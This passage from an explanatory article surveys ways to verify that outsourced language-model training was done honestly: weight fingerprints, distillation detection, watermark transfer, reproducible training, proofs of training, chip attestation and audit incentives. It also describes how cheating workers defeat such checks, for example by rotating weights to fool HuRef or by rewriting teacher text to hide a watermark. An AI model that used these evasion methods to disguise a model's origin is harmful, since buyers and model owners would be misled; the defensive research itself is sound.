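Both perfect scores come from the methods' own inventors. Neither set of results includes a test against a worker who knew the method and tried to defeat it, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might escape theirs. Zhu and colleagues have already defeated HuRef this way. They rotated Llama 2 and replaced its normalisation weights, which lowered HuRef's similarity scores for the copy from about 1 to about 0.1, as low as its scores for some unrelated models.

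Researchers are still proposing new fingerprints. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the singular values of the gate matrices. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and reordering or rotating the matrix does not change them.

### When does a high similarity mean nothing?

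Some parts of unrelated models look alike. Normalisation layers are the clearest example, because their weights usually start at 1 and remain mostly positive. Suppose two such layers have these weights:

a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9)

The cosine is the sum of the products divided by the product of the lengths:

(1.21 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.81) / (√4.04 · √4.04) = 4.00 / 4.04 = 0.99

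That looks like near-identity. Now subtract the average, 1, from every entry. This leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), whose products add up to 0. The patterns are unrelated, and the cosine was high only because all the entries are close to 1. In general, if the entries of both vectors have mean m and standard deviation s, and their patterns are unrelated, the cosine is about

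1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

A spread of 10% of the mean gives 0.99, and even a spread of 25% gives 0.94.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* shows this in real models. Someone had cited a cosine of 0.99 between normalisation layers as evidence that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air. Sionic AI added INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned GLM, and Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE to the comparison. The correlation in the table is the cosine after subtracting each vector's average.

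| Pair | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT (derived) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The first two rows are averages over layers, while the Phi figures are for the most similar layers, so the cosines are not strictly comparable. Still, Phi reached the same 0.99 that was used as evidence against Solar, so a cosine that high is not evidence of copying.

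The low correlation does not prove Solar's independence either. The normalisation weights Sionic AI compared make up less than 0.0002% of the model, and a worker can replace them without changing the outputs. Sionic AI concludes that these layers alone can't settle the question.

Comparing internal activations can mislead in the same way. REEF gave a similarity of 96% for Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, two unrelated 13-billion-weight models, while Zeng and colleagues' method gave 0.5%. Before accusing anyone, a verifier should therefore test any similarity measure on several pairs of models known to be unrelated, ideally with the same architecture and similar training data.

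An honest worker can also fail a valid test by using the same random seed as someone else. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small language models from two seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched clearly even when their data differed, while models with different seeds showed no significant match even when trained on the same data. A buyer who reuses one seed for several orders would therefore find matches between models that different workers trained from scratch. The buyer can avoid this by choosing a new seed for each order.

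### Would these tests catch a distilled model?

A student that starts from its own random weights and learns only from the teacher's answers inherits none of the teacher's weights, so the tests should not flag it as a copy. For the shuffling test, this follows from how the p-value works. Shuffling the teacher's hidden units doesn't change its answers, so every shuffled teacher would have produced the same student. The student should therefore be no more likely to match the teacher's actual order than any other.

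The test result changes if the worker starts the student from some of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues list DistilGPT2, a distilled version of GPT-2, as dependent on its teacher, and their test gave the pair a value of about 10^−63. Such a result shows that the student started from the teacher's weights, but it would not show whether the worker then distilled the model or fine-tuned it in the ordinary way.

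A student trained to copy the teacher's internal layers as well as its answers is harder to classify. The replacement layers in the Vicuna experiment also started from random weights, but the gate-and-up test still linked them to the originals. Evidently, training on a layer's outputs can recreate some of its hidden units. A worker needs the teacher's weights to train a student this way, so it is possible with an open model but not through a paid interface that returns only text.

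## Can a finished model's answers show that it learned from a teacher?

A student that starts from random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights, but it learns the teacher's habits, such as the teacher's phrasing and way of laying out a solution. A verifier can look for these habits in the student's answers, or measure how well the student predicts the teacher's text. Neither test needs a training record, so a buyer who has only the finished model can try both.

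Asking the model who made it doesn't work well. In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested prompts designed to make a student reveal its teacher's identity, and the prompts failed on all nine students. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which writes out its working (a reasoning trace) before it answers.

### Why does a close match prove so little?

A model that learned from a teacher should predict that teacher's text well. But a low loss on the text may only mean that it is plain enough for any model to predict easily.

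Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, fine-tuned four base models with 1.5 to 4 billion weights, each time on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers. They kept the 19 students that had become better at mathematics and tried to pick each one's teacher from four candidates. Choosing the candidate whose text the student predicted best gave the right teacher for only two of the 19, which is worse than guessing. Comparing the meaning of the answers identified the teacher for all seven students of Llama-3.3-70B but for only one of the other 12.

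Their solution is to compare the student with a reference, an earlier model from the same line that hasn't yet learned from the teacher:

score for teacher k = (reference's loss on k's text) − (student's loss on k's text)

Suppose teacher A writes plainly. The reference has a loss of 0.60 on A's text and the student has 0.55, so A scores 0.05. On teacher B's text, the losses are 1.20 and 0.90, so B scores 0.30. The student predicts A's text better than B's, but it has improved far more on B's, which suggests that B is the teacher.

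With the base model as the reference, this method found the right teacher for all 19 students, using questions from a different dataset than the training data. It could identify the teacher after a student had trained on just 32 examples. Rawat and colleagues also tested seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the method picked R1 from ten candidates every time.

The verifier needs token probabilities from the student and the reference, which a buyer can compute from the weights. The candidate teachers only need to supply text, but it must include their reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they identified none of the public students correctly. Providers of closed models often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so their models are harder to test for.

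The method's success also depends on how the worker queried the teacher. When Rawat and colleagues gave Llama unusual instructions that changed its style, they identified it as the teacher for only two of four students. This rose to three when they first showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's own answers.

A suitable reference model may not exist if the buyer ordered training from scratch. A model with random weights has nearly the same loss on all text, about 10.4 per token with a vocabulary of 32,000. Using it as the reference would add about the same number to every teacher's score, so the result would be no better than the simple comparison that failed. The buyer would need a similar model that someone had trained honestly. A checkpoint from the worker's own run would help only if the worker started using the teacher after that checkpoint.

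Deciding whether there was a teacher at all is harder than choosing one from a list. Rawat and colleagues measured the gap between the top two candidates' scores and looked for a threshold that would separate lists containing the real teacher from lists without it. When they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, the classification was correct in 83% of cases. With teachers that were new to the test, it was correct in 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

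They then added a significance test and required the same result on two sets of questions. With familiar teachers, this version produced no false positives, but it missed six of the seven students of Llama, which writes no reasoning traces. With new teachers, it identified a wrong teacher in five of the 19 cases where the real one was missing from the list.

### How would an honest model have scored?

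When no suitable reference exists, the verifier can train some models for comparison. Chen and Du call these shadow models, because they imitate the ways in which the suspect might have been made. The test works as follows:

1. Choose 500 questions and collect the teacher's reasoning for each.
2. Train 50 copies of a base model on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers. Each copy gets a random half of the questions.
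3. For each question, measure how well each shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning. Fit one bell curve to the results of the distilled models and another to those of the independent models.
4. Measure the suspect in the same way and add up the evidence from all the questions:

Λ = Σ log( P_distilled(g_i) / P_independent(g_i) )

Here g_i is the suspect's result on question i, and the two values of P are the heights of the curves at g_i. A positive term means the result looks more like a distilled model's. The p-value comes from the suspect's rank among the independent shadows, just as the shuffling test for copied weights ranks the source among its shuffled copies.

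On a single question, a distilled model looks more suspicious than an independent one only about 67% of the time. But adding up the evidence from 500 questions completely separated the distilled models from the independent ones. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the base of all the suspects, the test caught every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. It did equally well when it used only the student's most likely next token instead of its probabilities.

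The lowest possible p-value with 50 independent shadow models is 1/51, or about 0.02. A verifier who wanted a p-value of 0.001 would have to train 999 of them. Training that many may be affordable for a small fine-tuning job, but not for a model trained from scratch.

The p-value is also valid only if an honest worker would have trained the model in the same way as the independent shadows. A buyer who fixed the training procedure can use it for the shadows, but one who left it to the worker has to guess what an honest worker would have done. Chen and Du also assume that the verifier's questions were in the suspect's training data. The owner of a teacher might identify such questions from access logs, and a buyer who supplied the training questions already has them. The experiment didn't include suspects that had learned from another teacher, so it doesn't show whether the test can tell two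 teachers apart.

Suspects trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning got lower scores, especially when a different model had written the paraphrases. The test still flagged all of them at a significance level of 0.05, with 20 shadows of each kind. Training the distilled shadows on paraphrased text restored the clear separation.

### What if the verifier doesn't have the training data?

If the worker delivers the weights but keeps the data secret, the verifier can generate test inputs. For image classifiers, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, trained a generator to produce pictures that the student classifies with confidence and that cause internal activations similar to those from its real training data. They showed the pictures to the student and each candidate teacher, and chose the teacher whose class probabilities were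 closest to the student's. The verifier needs the student's weights, but only query access to the teachers.

Using 100 synthetic images, Shi and colleagues identified the right teacher for 87% of student models on CIFAR-10, compared with 25% for guessing among four candidates. On ImageNet, they identified it for 75%, compared with 33% for guessing among three. They used a related method to compare ten public text-to-image models with their possible teachers, and it was right every time once it had 50 images from each model. They did not test language models.

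The method can fail when the teacher's share of the training loss is below half, because the student may then be no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model. A worker can still benefit from a smaller share, such as the 0.2 in Lu and Liu's experiments.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues propose that a student picks up some of its teacher's routing patterns, meaning which experts handle which subjects and which ones work together, and they look for these patterns as evidence of distillation. Many models have no experts or don't reveal their routing. To test one of these, the verifier trains a mixture-of-experts model to imitate its answers to 280 prompts, then examines the imitation's routing.

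The researchers trained nine pairs of students, distilling one student in each pair from DeepSeek-R1 and training the other without it. They then tried to identify the distilled student in each pair. Using the students' real routing, they got eight pairs right, which they report as 94% because they averaged over groups of tasks. Using imitations of both teacher and student, they got all nine right.

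It's unclear how much of this success comes from inherited routing. The imitations learned only from text, so any trace of the teacher in them must also be in the text. A simpler classifier of writing style got seven of the nine pairs right, and a difference of one or two pairs could easily be luck. A buyer also has only one model, with no matching undistilled model to compare it to.

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, ask which questions a student saw in training rather than who its teacher was. (This is a third Zhang group, separate from the two whose work on training records came up earlier.) Their test needs the student's token probabilities but not the teacher's answers. It relies on the fact that a model is more certain of its words when it answers a question it trained on. The verifier takes the first 300 tokens of the student's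 answer and computes

S = average of (1 − p_i)^0.6

where p_i is the probability the student gave to the i-th token it wrote, and the average covers tokens with a probability below 1. A low score suggests a familiar question.

The test did best on a student with 32 billion weights, where it found 47% of the training questions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A training question looked more familiar than an unused one 92% of the time. On another dataset, this happened only 56% to 65% of the time, depending on the student's size. The test still beat the alternatives when the worker had reworded the questions.

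A buyer could use this test to check whether a model trained on a public set of questions with model-written solutions. A positive result wouldn't prove distillation, because the worker might have paired the same questions with solutions written by people.

### What if the teacher's owner marked its text?

A teacher's owner can make detection easier by adding a statistical watermark to all of the teacher's output. One common design uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half at each step, and makes the teacher slightly more likely to produce green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens to detect the watermark.

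*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and Fernandez, 2024) shows that a student picks up this preference. With access to the student's weights, the paper's method detected training on marked text with a p-value below 0.00001, even when only 5% of the training text was marked.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple formula for the strength of such evidence. If a share g of the student's next tokens is green in n different contexts, and chance would give a share γ, the p-value is at most

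exp(−2n · (g − γ)²)

With γ = 0.5 and 10,000 contexts, a green share of 51% gives a p-value of 0.14, which is not statistically significant, while a share of 52% gives 0.0003.

Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic watermarks text from its Claude models worldwide to comply with European transparency rules, using a version of SynthID-Text, an open-source method from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some older models may not carry the watermark reliably if the customer changes the sampling settings.

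Detecting a watermark from a student's text alone is hard because counting green tokens works only where the same short sequences come up again. *Watermark Basins* describes a test that doesn't depend on such repeats. The verifier asks the student roughly 1,900 questions on one subject. For each answer, they compute the gradient that would make a small, unrelated model more likely to write it. They do the same for answers that the teacher writes with its real key and with 999 decoy keys, and remove the patterns that also appear in models with no watermark. If the student never saw marked text, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of matching the student best.

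The experiment used 24 student architectures, with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights, and 1,200 students for each version of the watermark. The versions differ in how many preceding tokens determine the mark. The table shows the share of students each test caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Preceding tokens used | Gradient test | Counting marked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
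| 3 | 45% | 1% |

Most of the students that the gradient test missed had failed to learn the task, so a buyer would probably have rejected them anyway. In a smaller test with SynthID, the method Anthropic adapted, the gradient test detected between 78% and 100% of students. The teacher in that test was a DeepSeek model, so the result doesn't show how well Claude's mark transfers to students.

Mixing unmarked text into the training data weakens the trace. With three preceding tokens and a 1% false-alarm rate, the gradient test did no better than chance when at most a tenth of the training examples carried the mark, but it caught more than 90% of students when three quarters did. The verifier also has to ask questions close to what the student learned from the teacher. Students that had learned mathematics from the teacher were detected 83% of the time on questions from the same collection,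 10% on grade-school problems and 4% on programming.

Compressing a student barely affected detection unless it also ruined the model. Further fine-tuning on unmarked text mattered much more and could reduce the gradient test to chance. But the mark was still in the weights, and an older test that uses the weights and the original training text caught at least 95% of these students with a 1% false alarm rate. Rewriting the teacher's text before training had a similar effect, hiding the mark from tests of the student's answers but not from tests of its weights. A buyer who receives the weights and the training data can therefore check for distillation more reliably than an outsider who can only ask the model questions. It may be even simpler for the buyer to check the training text itself for the watermark.

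Xu and colleagues tried to make the mark easier for a student to learn. The ordinary method favours all green tokens equally, including unlikely ones that a student seldom picks up. Their method uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate the probability q of each token, and changes the teacher's score for a token in proportion to

q · (1 − L) if the token is green, and −q · L if it is red

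where L is the total probability of all green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.30 gets a boost of 0.15, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.005. At the same level of teacher accuracy on school mathematics, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. It also worked when the real student had a different architecture from the stand-in. The students had about 3 billion weights, and the evidence again became weaker as the marked share of the training data fell.

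A strong mark of this kind makes the teacher less accurate, so Xu and colleagues expect providers to use it only for customers they already suspect. A worker whom the provider didn't suspect would then receive text without such a mark, as ordinary customers would.

Only the teacher's owner has the watermark key, so a buyer would have to guess which provider to ask and persuade it to help. Watermarks also don't help if the worker runs an open model on their own machines, because the worker then controls the software that adds the mark as it generates text.

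### How often would an accusation be right?

A test with a low rate of false alarms can still produce many false accusations if most workers are honest. Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 models, one from each worker, and 5% of the workers distilled theirs. A test with the figures reported by Chen and Du would catch all 50, but it would also flag 2% of the 950 honest workers, or 19 people. Only 50 of the 69 accusations, about 72%, would be right.

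In general, if b is the share of workers who distil, t the share of them that the test catches, and f the share of honest workers it flags, then the share of accusations that are right is

b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

The table shows how much the answer depends on each number.

| Workers who distil | Distillers caught | Honest workers flagged | Accusations per 1,000 workers | Accusations that are right |
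|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 2% | 69 | 72% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 30 | 34% |
| 20% | 100% | 2% | 216 | 93% |
| 5% | 45% | 0.1% | 23 | 96% |
| 5% | 100% | 33% | 366 | 14% |

The fourth row uses the weakest result of the gradient test for watermarks. At that level the test misses more than half of the distillers, but a worker it flags is far more likely to have distilled than one flagged in the first row. A buyer who wants to punish cheats without harming honest workers should therefore care more about avoiding false alarms than about catching every distiller. Passing such a test is only weak evidence of honesty, because it lowers the probability of distillation only from 5% to about 3%.

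In the last row, the buyer doesn't know which teacher to suspect and tests 20, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm. If those chances are independent, 33% of honest workers will match at least one teacher. A stricter threshold would help, as it does when a buyer compares weights with those of many models, but shadow models make it expensive.

A second test can also reduce false accusations. If two tests each flag 2% of honest workers for unrelated reasons, only 0.04% fail both, and more than 99% of the remaining accusations are right. But two tests can be wrong for the same reason. An honest worker's model that happens to write like the teacher might fail every test based on its answers, so checking the training data would help more than adding another test of its answers.

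### When are the answers misleading?

The calculation above assumes that honest workers never use a teacher's text, but they may pick up chatbot answers from web crawls without knowing it. The gradient test would probably not flag a small amount, though Sander and Fernandez detected the mark when only 5% of the training text carried it. A worker could therefore test positive after training on a teacher's text by accident.

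Related models can also be hard to tell apart. Rawat and colleagues applied their method to well-known models with disputed or unknown histories. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and placed OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ near the top of the possible teachers for DeepSeek-R1. If these results are right, a student of QwQ-32B could carry traces of several models that the student's maker never used. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the method ranked DeepSeek-R1 and the early QwQ highest, but all three models may instead have learned from o1. Rawat and colleagues also lacked a good reference model for GPT-OSS and had to use the much older GPT-2 XL. They call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the research.

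Even an unusual habit may not identify a teacher. OpenAI's o1 and o3 often use rare typographic characters, and Rawat and colleagues tested whether students predict o1's text better with these characters than with plain codes in their place. For four students of o1, the loss differed by 0.057 to 0.073 between the two versions. But three of Google's Gemma 3 models, which they had chosen as controls, also had statistically significant gaps of up to 0.037.

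Rawat and colleagues studied only students with a single teacher. A worker may use several teachers, or have one model rewrite another's answers. If the answers were rewritten, Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would identify the model that first produced them, the model that rewrote them, or neither. They also studied only distillation in the last stage of training. A worker who distils early and then trains on ordinary data for a long time might leave a much fainter trace.

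For a buyer who ordered training from scratch, the biggest gap in the evidence is that the language-model students in these experiments all started from pretrained weights. Most had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many learned from only a few hundred or a few thousand of the teacher's answers. A student that learns from a teacher starting at its first step is trained on far more of the teacher's text, which could make the trace stronger, but none of these experiments tested that.

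## Can the ordered computation be enforced instead of inferred?

Tests on a finished model give the buyer probabilities, and most of them need a list of suspected teachers. A buyer can avoid both limitations by fixing the whole training program in advance. The program includes the starting weights, the data and their order, the loss, the optimiser's settings and even the way the computer rounds its results. These determine the final weights down to the last bit. A distilled model then counts as a wrong result, as a model from a run that stopped early would, so the verifier doesn't have to know whether there was a teacher.

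This works best when the contract specifies the procedure. If it leaves the procedure to the worker, the buyer can still require the worker to write the program and commit to it before the run. But that program may include distillation, so the buyer has to read it.

To check that the worker ran the program, the buyer can have someone repeat the run exactly, demand a cryptographic proof, rely on a chip that signs a report of what it ran, or audit random parts of the run and penalise cheating.

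### Making two machines agree

Rounding noise normally keeps an honest repeat of a training run from matching the original. To remove this noise, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, have the worker compute each layer with 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than the model needs, and round the result to 32 bits. The differences between machines are in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

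Rounding fails when a value lies close to the boundary between two rounded numbers. If one machine gets 0.12499 and the other gets 0.12501, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13, and the difference spreads through every later step. The worker therefore logs the direction of rounding for values near a boundary, and the verifier copies it.

This produced identical weights on every pairing of three types of Nvidia processor, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Training took the worker 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and repeating it took the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The main drawback is the size of the log, which even when compressed was about 96 megabytes per step for the image classifier, or roughly 7.5 terabytes for its 100 epochs. The verifier needed only about 25 of the logged decisions in each step, but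 nobody can yet predict which ones it will need.

A dishonest worker could also falsify the log. If n rounding decisions matter, the worker can choose among up to 2^n slightly different models. But all of them come from the ordered data and settings, so falsifying the log can't make a distilled model pass. Srivastava and colleagues also found that differences between processors changed the model much less than shuffling the training data differently did.

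*Verde* needs no log because its software fixes the order of the additions. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum. The processor can work on many entries at once, but it must add the terms of each entry in the same order on every machine. This leaves some of the processor's capacity unused. Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 processor and 374% longer on the smaller T4. The software handles only 32-bit arithmetic and one processor per worker, but companies train large models on thousands of processors.

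A buyer can reduce this overhead by having the verifier use the same type of processor as the worker. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that bit-exact training of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 processors took only 1.6% to 8.2% longer than ordinary training. Bit-exact training is harder when a single layer is split across several processors, because the settings that make communication between them repeatable cut its speed by 64% to 89%.

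*TAO* (2025) describes a system that accepts small differences within an error limit for each operation instead of requiring exact agreement, so everyone can use ordinary fast software. Limits on single operations should be much tighter than a threshold for a long stretch of training, but a worker could still cheat within them.

### How a dispute works

When honest runs match exactly, the verifier can compare their hashes. In *Verde*, the buyer gives the same job to at least two workers and accepts the result if the hashes match. If they differ, a referee finds the first point of disagreement and checks only that. The buyer can be the referee, since this takes far less computing power than training.

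Suppose the job has 10,000 steps, and worker B secretly switches to a teacher's probabilities at step 6,238. Worker A is honest.

1. Both workers have saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and they send the referee the hashes. These match up to step 6,200 and differ at step 6,300.
2. Both workers rerun those 100 steps and send a hash for each one. The hashes match up to step 6,237 and differ at step 6,238.
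3. Both rerun step 6,238 and send a hash for every operation in it, such as a matrix multiplication. The first difference is in the operation that computes the loss.
4. Both reveal the details of this operation. Worker B's version takes the teacher's probabilities as an input, which the ordered program doesn't have. The referee rejects worker B's result.

Each worker has rerun 101 steps, about 1% of the job, and the referee hasn't had to calculate anything. If worker B had used the right loss on text written by a teacher, the first difference would have been in the batch of data, which the referee can compare with the order. The referee has to redo a calculation only if the workers agree on an operation and its inputs but report different outputs. Even then, the referee redoes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

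Srivastava and colleagues use a similar search when there is only one worker. If the buyer becomes suspicious, a verifier retrains the whole model. The worker and the verifier each arrange their checkpoint hashes in a tree, where every hash summarises the two below it. If the top hashes differ, they follow the mismatch down the tree to find where the checkpoints first differ. With 78,000 checkpoints, the search goes down 17 levels. A judge who can't train a whole model can then rerun just the disputed stretch. This also protects the worker against a false accusation.

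Srivastava and colleagues' method requires a second complete run only when someone complains, while the buyer in *Verde* pays for at least two complete runs from the start. If each run takes 67% longer than normal, two runs use about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run.

*Verde* also needs at least one honest worker. If two workers submit the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. If they submit different false results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. The buyer should therefore choose workers who are unlikely to collude and check that they don't rent machines from the same firm.

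### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of training lets a verifier check the computation without a second run or an honest second worker. The worker commits to the data and the starting weights, trains the model, and produces a file showing that each update follows from the one before. The verifier can check the file in seconds without seeing the data or weights, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

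A small file can cover billions of multiplications because checking a result at random takes much less work than recomputing it. Suppose the worker claims that

(1 2; 3 4) · (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The verifier picks a random vector, say (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, the second matrix turns (1, 2) into (17, 23), and the first turns that into (63, 143). On the right, the claimed product also gives (63, 143). If the worker had written 23 instead of 22, the right side would be (65, 143), and the verifier would notice. For large matrices this takes far less work than multiplying them, and if the random numbers come from a huge range, a false product almost never passes.

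Proof systems use a more elaborate version of this idea, together with commitments that hide the numbers. Some functions, such as exponentials, don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so the worker instead proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Sanjam Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea of such proofs for training in 2023. They proved the training of a logistic regression, a very simple model with about a thousand weights. One pass over about 262,000 examples took 72 seconds, excluding preparation, and the proof was 350 megabytes. Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited the same model by exact repetition in 7 seconds, using 106 kilobytes of storage.

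Researchers soon turned to neural networks. *zkDL* (2023) covers a network with eight layers, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) covers an image classifier, and *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) covers a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. The largest model with a proved training step is OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights. Liao, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it in *zkLoRA* (2025).

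| Model | Weights | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network | 10 million | A full update on 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| Image classifier | 10 million | A full update on 16 examples | 15 minutes |
| Recurrent network | 12 million | A full update | 70 seconds |
| OPT-13B | 13 billion | A LoRA update on one example | 4 minutes, plus 9 for commitments |

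In the 13-billion-weight result, Liao and colleagues trained only small LoRA matrices added to one part of each layer, so it doesn't show that anyone can prove the training of such a model from scratch. Verification took less than four seconds, but proving took about 13 minutes per example. At that rate, a fine-tuning job with 1,000 steps of one example each would take more than nine days to prove. With 16 examples in each step, it would take about five months if the time grows in proportion.

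*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster LoRA proofs, which take 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, so doubling the size of the added matrices nearly doubles the time. The worker can combine the proofs of all the steps into one. The final file in that system was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop verified it in under a fifth of a second. Combining proofs helps the verifier, but the worker still has to prove every step.

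According to *Verde*, producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Existing systems also prove calculations done in whole numbers, while graphics processors use floating-point numbers and round as they go. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one the processor normally performs.

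They propose a system that would need far less computation because the worker would prove only randomly chosen parts of the run. The worker would commit to the program, data and starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. A device the verifier controls would record traffic between the worker's machines, so the worker couldn't invent the run afterwards. The verifier would later choose steps and individual numbers within them, and the worker would prove that the committed program produced those numbers.

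Checking 4,605 randomly chosen numbers in a result is almost certain to find an error if at least 1% of the numbers are wrong. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the check misses it 63% of the time. The check should catch distillation, which changes nearly every number in the gradient, but it might miss tampering that changes far fewer.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a large training run. Nobody has built the complete system, and they estimate that a working version is about three years away. They think the riskiest missing part is a proof of the backward pass, which computes the gradients, for a model with at least a million weights. The systems in the table have done this with whole numbers, so the hard part is presumably doing it with floating-point numbers.

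Some proofs about trained models don't cover the training. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model reaches a certain loss on texts that the verifier chose after the worker had committed to the weights. This order stops the worker from tuning the model to those texts, but a distilled model with a low enough loss would also pass. For a model with 13 billion weights, they estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights. They consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current methods, and they warn against treating their certificate as evidence of a model's origin.

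A buyer who receives a "proof of training" should therefore check what it proves. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes proofs of every update from proofs that the finished model has a given property.

### Trusting the chip

Some processors can produce a signed report of the software they run. This is called attestation, and it takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. The machine hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash, and the buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor supports attestation, but its report covers only the graphics processor and its built-in software. The training program starts on the machine's main processor, so the buyer needs a report from that as well.

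These reports show that a particular program started on genuine chips in a protected mode. The program must also hash its data, starting weights and final weights, and include those hashes in a signed report, so that the report connects the program to the delivered model. The buyer then knows that the agreed program turned this data into this model. If the worker changes the loss to distil, the program's hash changes too.

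The buyer has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and the protection of its keys. Srivastava and colleagues note that the protected mode slows training, and warn that customers lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one processor. With that key, a worker could sign reports for runs that never happened. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the H100's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because a worker suspected of cheating often has the machine in their own building. A buyer can reduce the risk by requiring the worker to use machines in a third party's data centre.

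Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few firms make such chips, so countries checking each other's training would all have to trust those firms. That may matter less to a commercial buyer, who probably already relies on one of them for computing.

### Making cheating unprofitable

A buyer may accept that some cheating will go unnoticed, as long as a worker who tries it can expect to lose money. Zhao and colleagues call this incentive security. The worker commits to checkpoints from a run with a fixed seed, and the verifier replays a few random stages exactly.

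Suppose the worker fakes 20% of the stages at no cost, and the verifier audits five at random. Each audited stage has an 80% chance of being honest, so the chance of catching the worker is

1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

Faking saves the worker 20% of the training cost. To cancel this saving on average, a worker who is caught must lose at least 0.2 / 0.67, or about 0.3 times the training cost. In general, if the worker fakes a share s of the stages, the verifier audits m of them, and honest training costs C, the loss P must satisfy

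P > s · C / (1 − (1 − s)^m)

With five audits, this gives:

| Share of stages faked | Chance of catching the worker | Loss needed, relative to training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 97% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

A penalty of 0.3 times the training cost would therefore deter a worker from faking a fifth of the run, but not from faking all of it. P includes any payment the worker forfeits, so withholding payment is enough for every row if the price exceeds the training cost and the buyer pays only after the audit. A buyer who pays in advance should ask for a deposit larger than the full training cost.

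Distilling saves less than faking because the worker still has to train something. If distilling saves 60% of the cost of each affected stage, as in the earlier example, the loss needed to deter a worker from distilling a fifth of the run falls from 0.30 to 0.18 times the training cost.

When Zhao and colleagues tested their scheme with a price of twice the training cost and no fine, honest training was the most profitable choice even when each verifier checked only one of 1,000 stages. With ten or more checks, a worker lost money if they honestly trained fewer than 90% of the stages. Checking 50 stages took each verifier 6.1% of the training time, or about 30% in total for the five verifiers used per job.

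Their "distillation-based spoofing" test didn't involve a student that learned from a teacher, but exact replay should catch a student trained with the wrong loss or data.

The scheme uses several verifiers because a paid verifier may cheat too. If the audits work so well that no worker cheats, a verifier can save effort by approving everything without checking. Zhao and colleagues call this the verifier's dilemma. They address it by having the worker train some stages, 20% in the experiments, with one of two alternative random seeds. Verifiers earn a reward for reporting the correct seed and pay a penalty for a wrong answer, so they have a reason to replay the stages even when every worker is honest.

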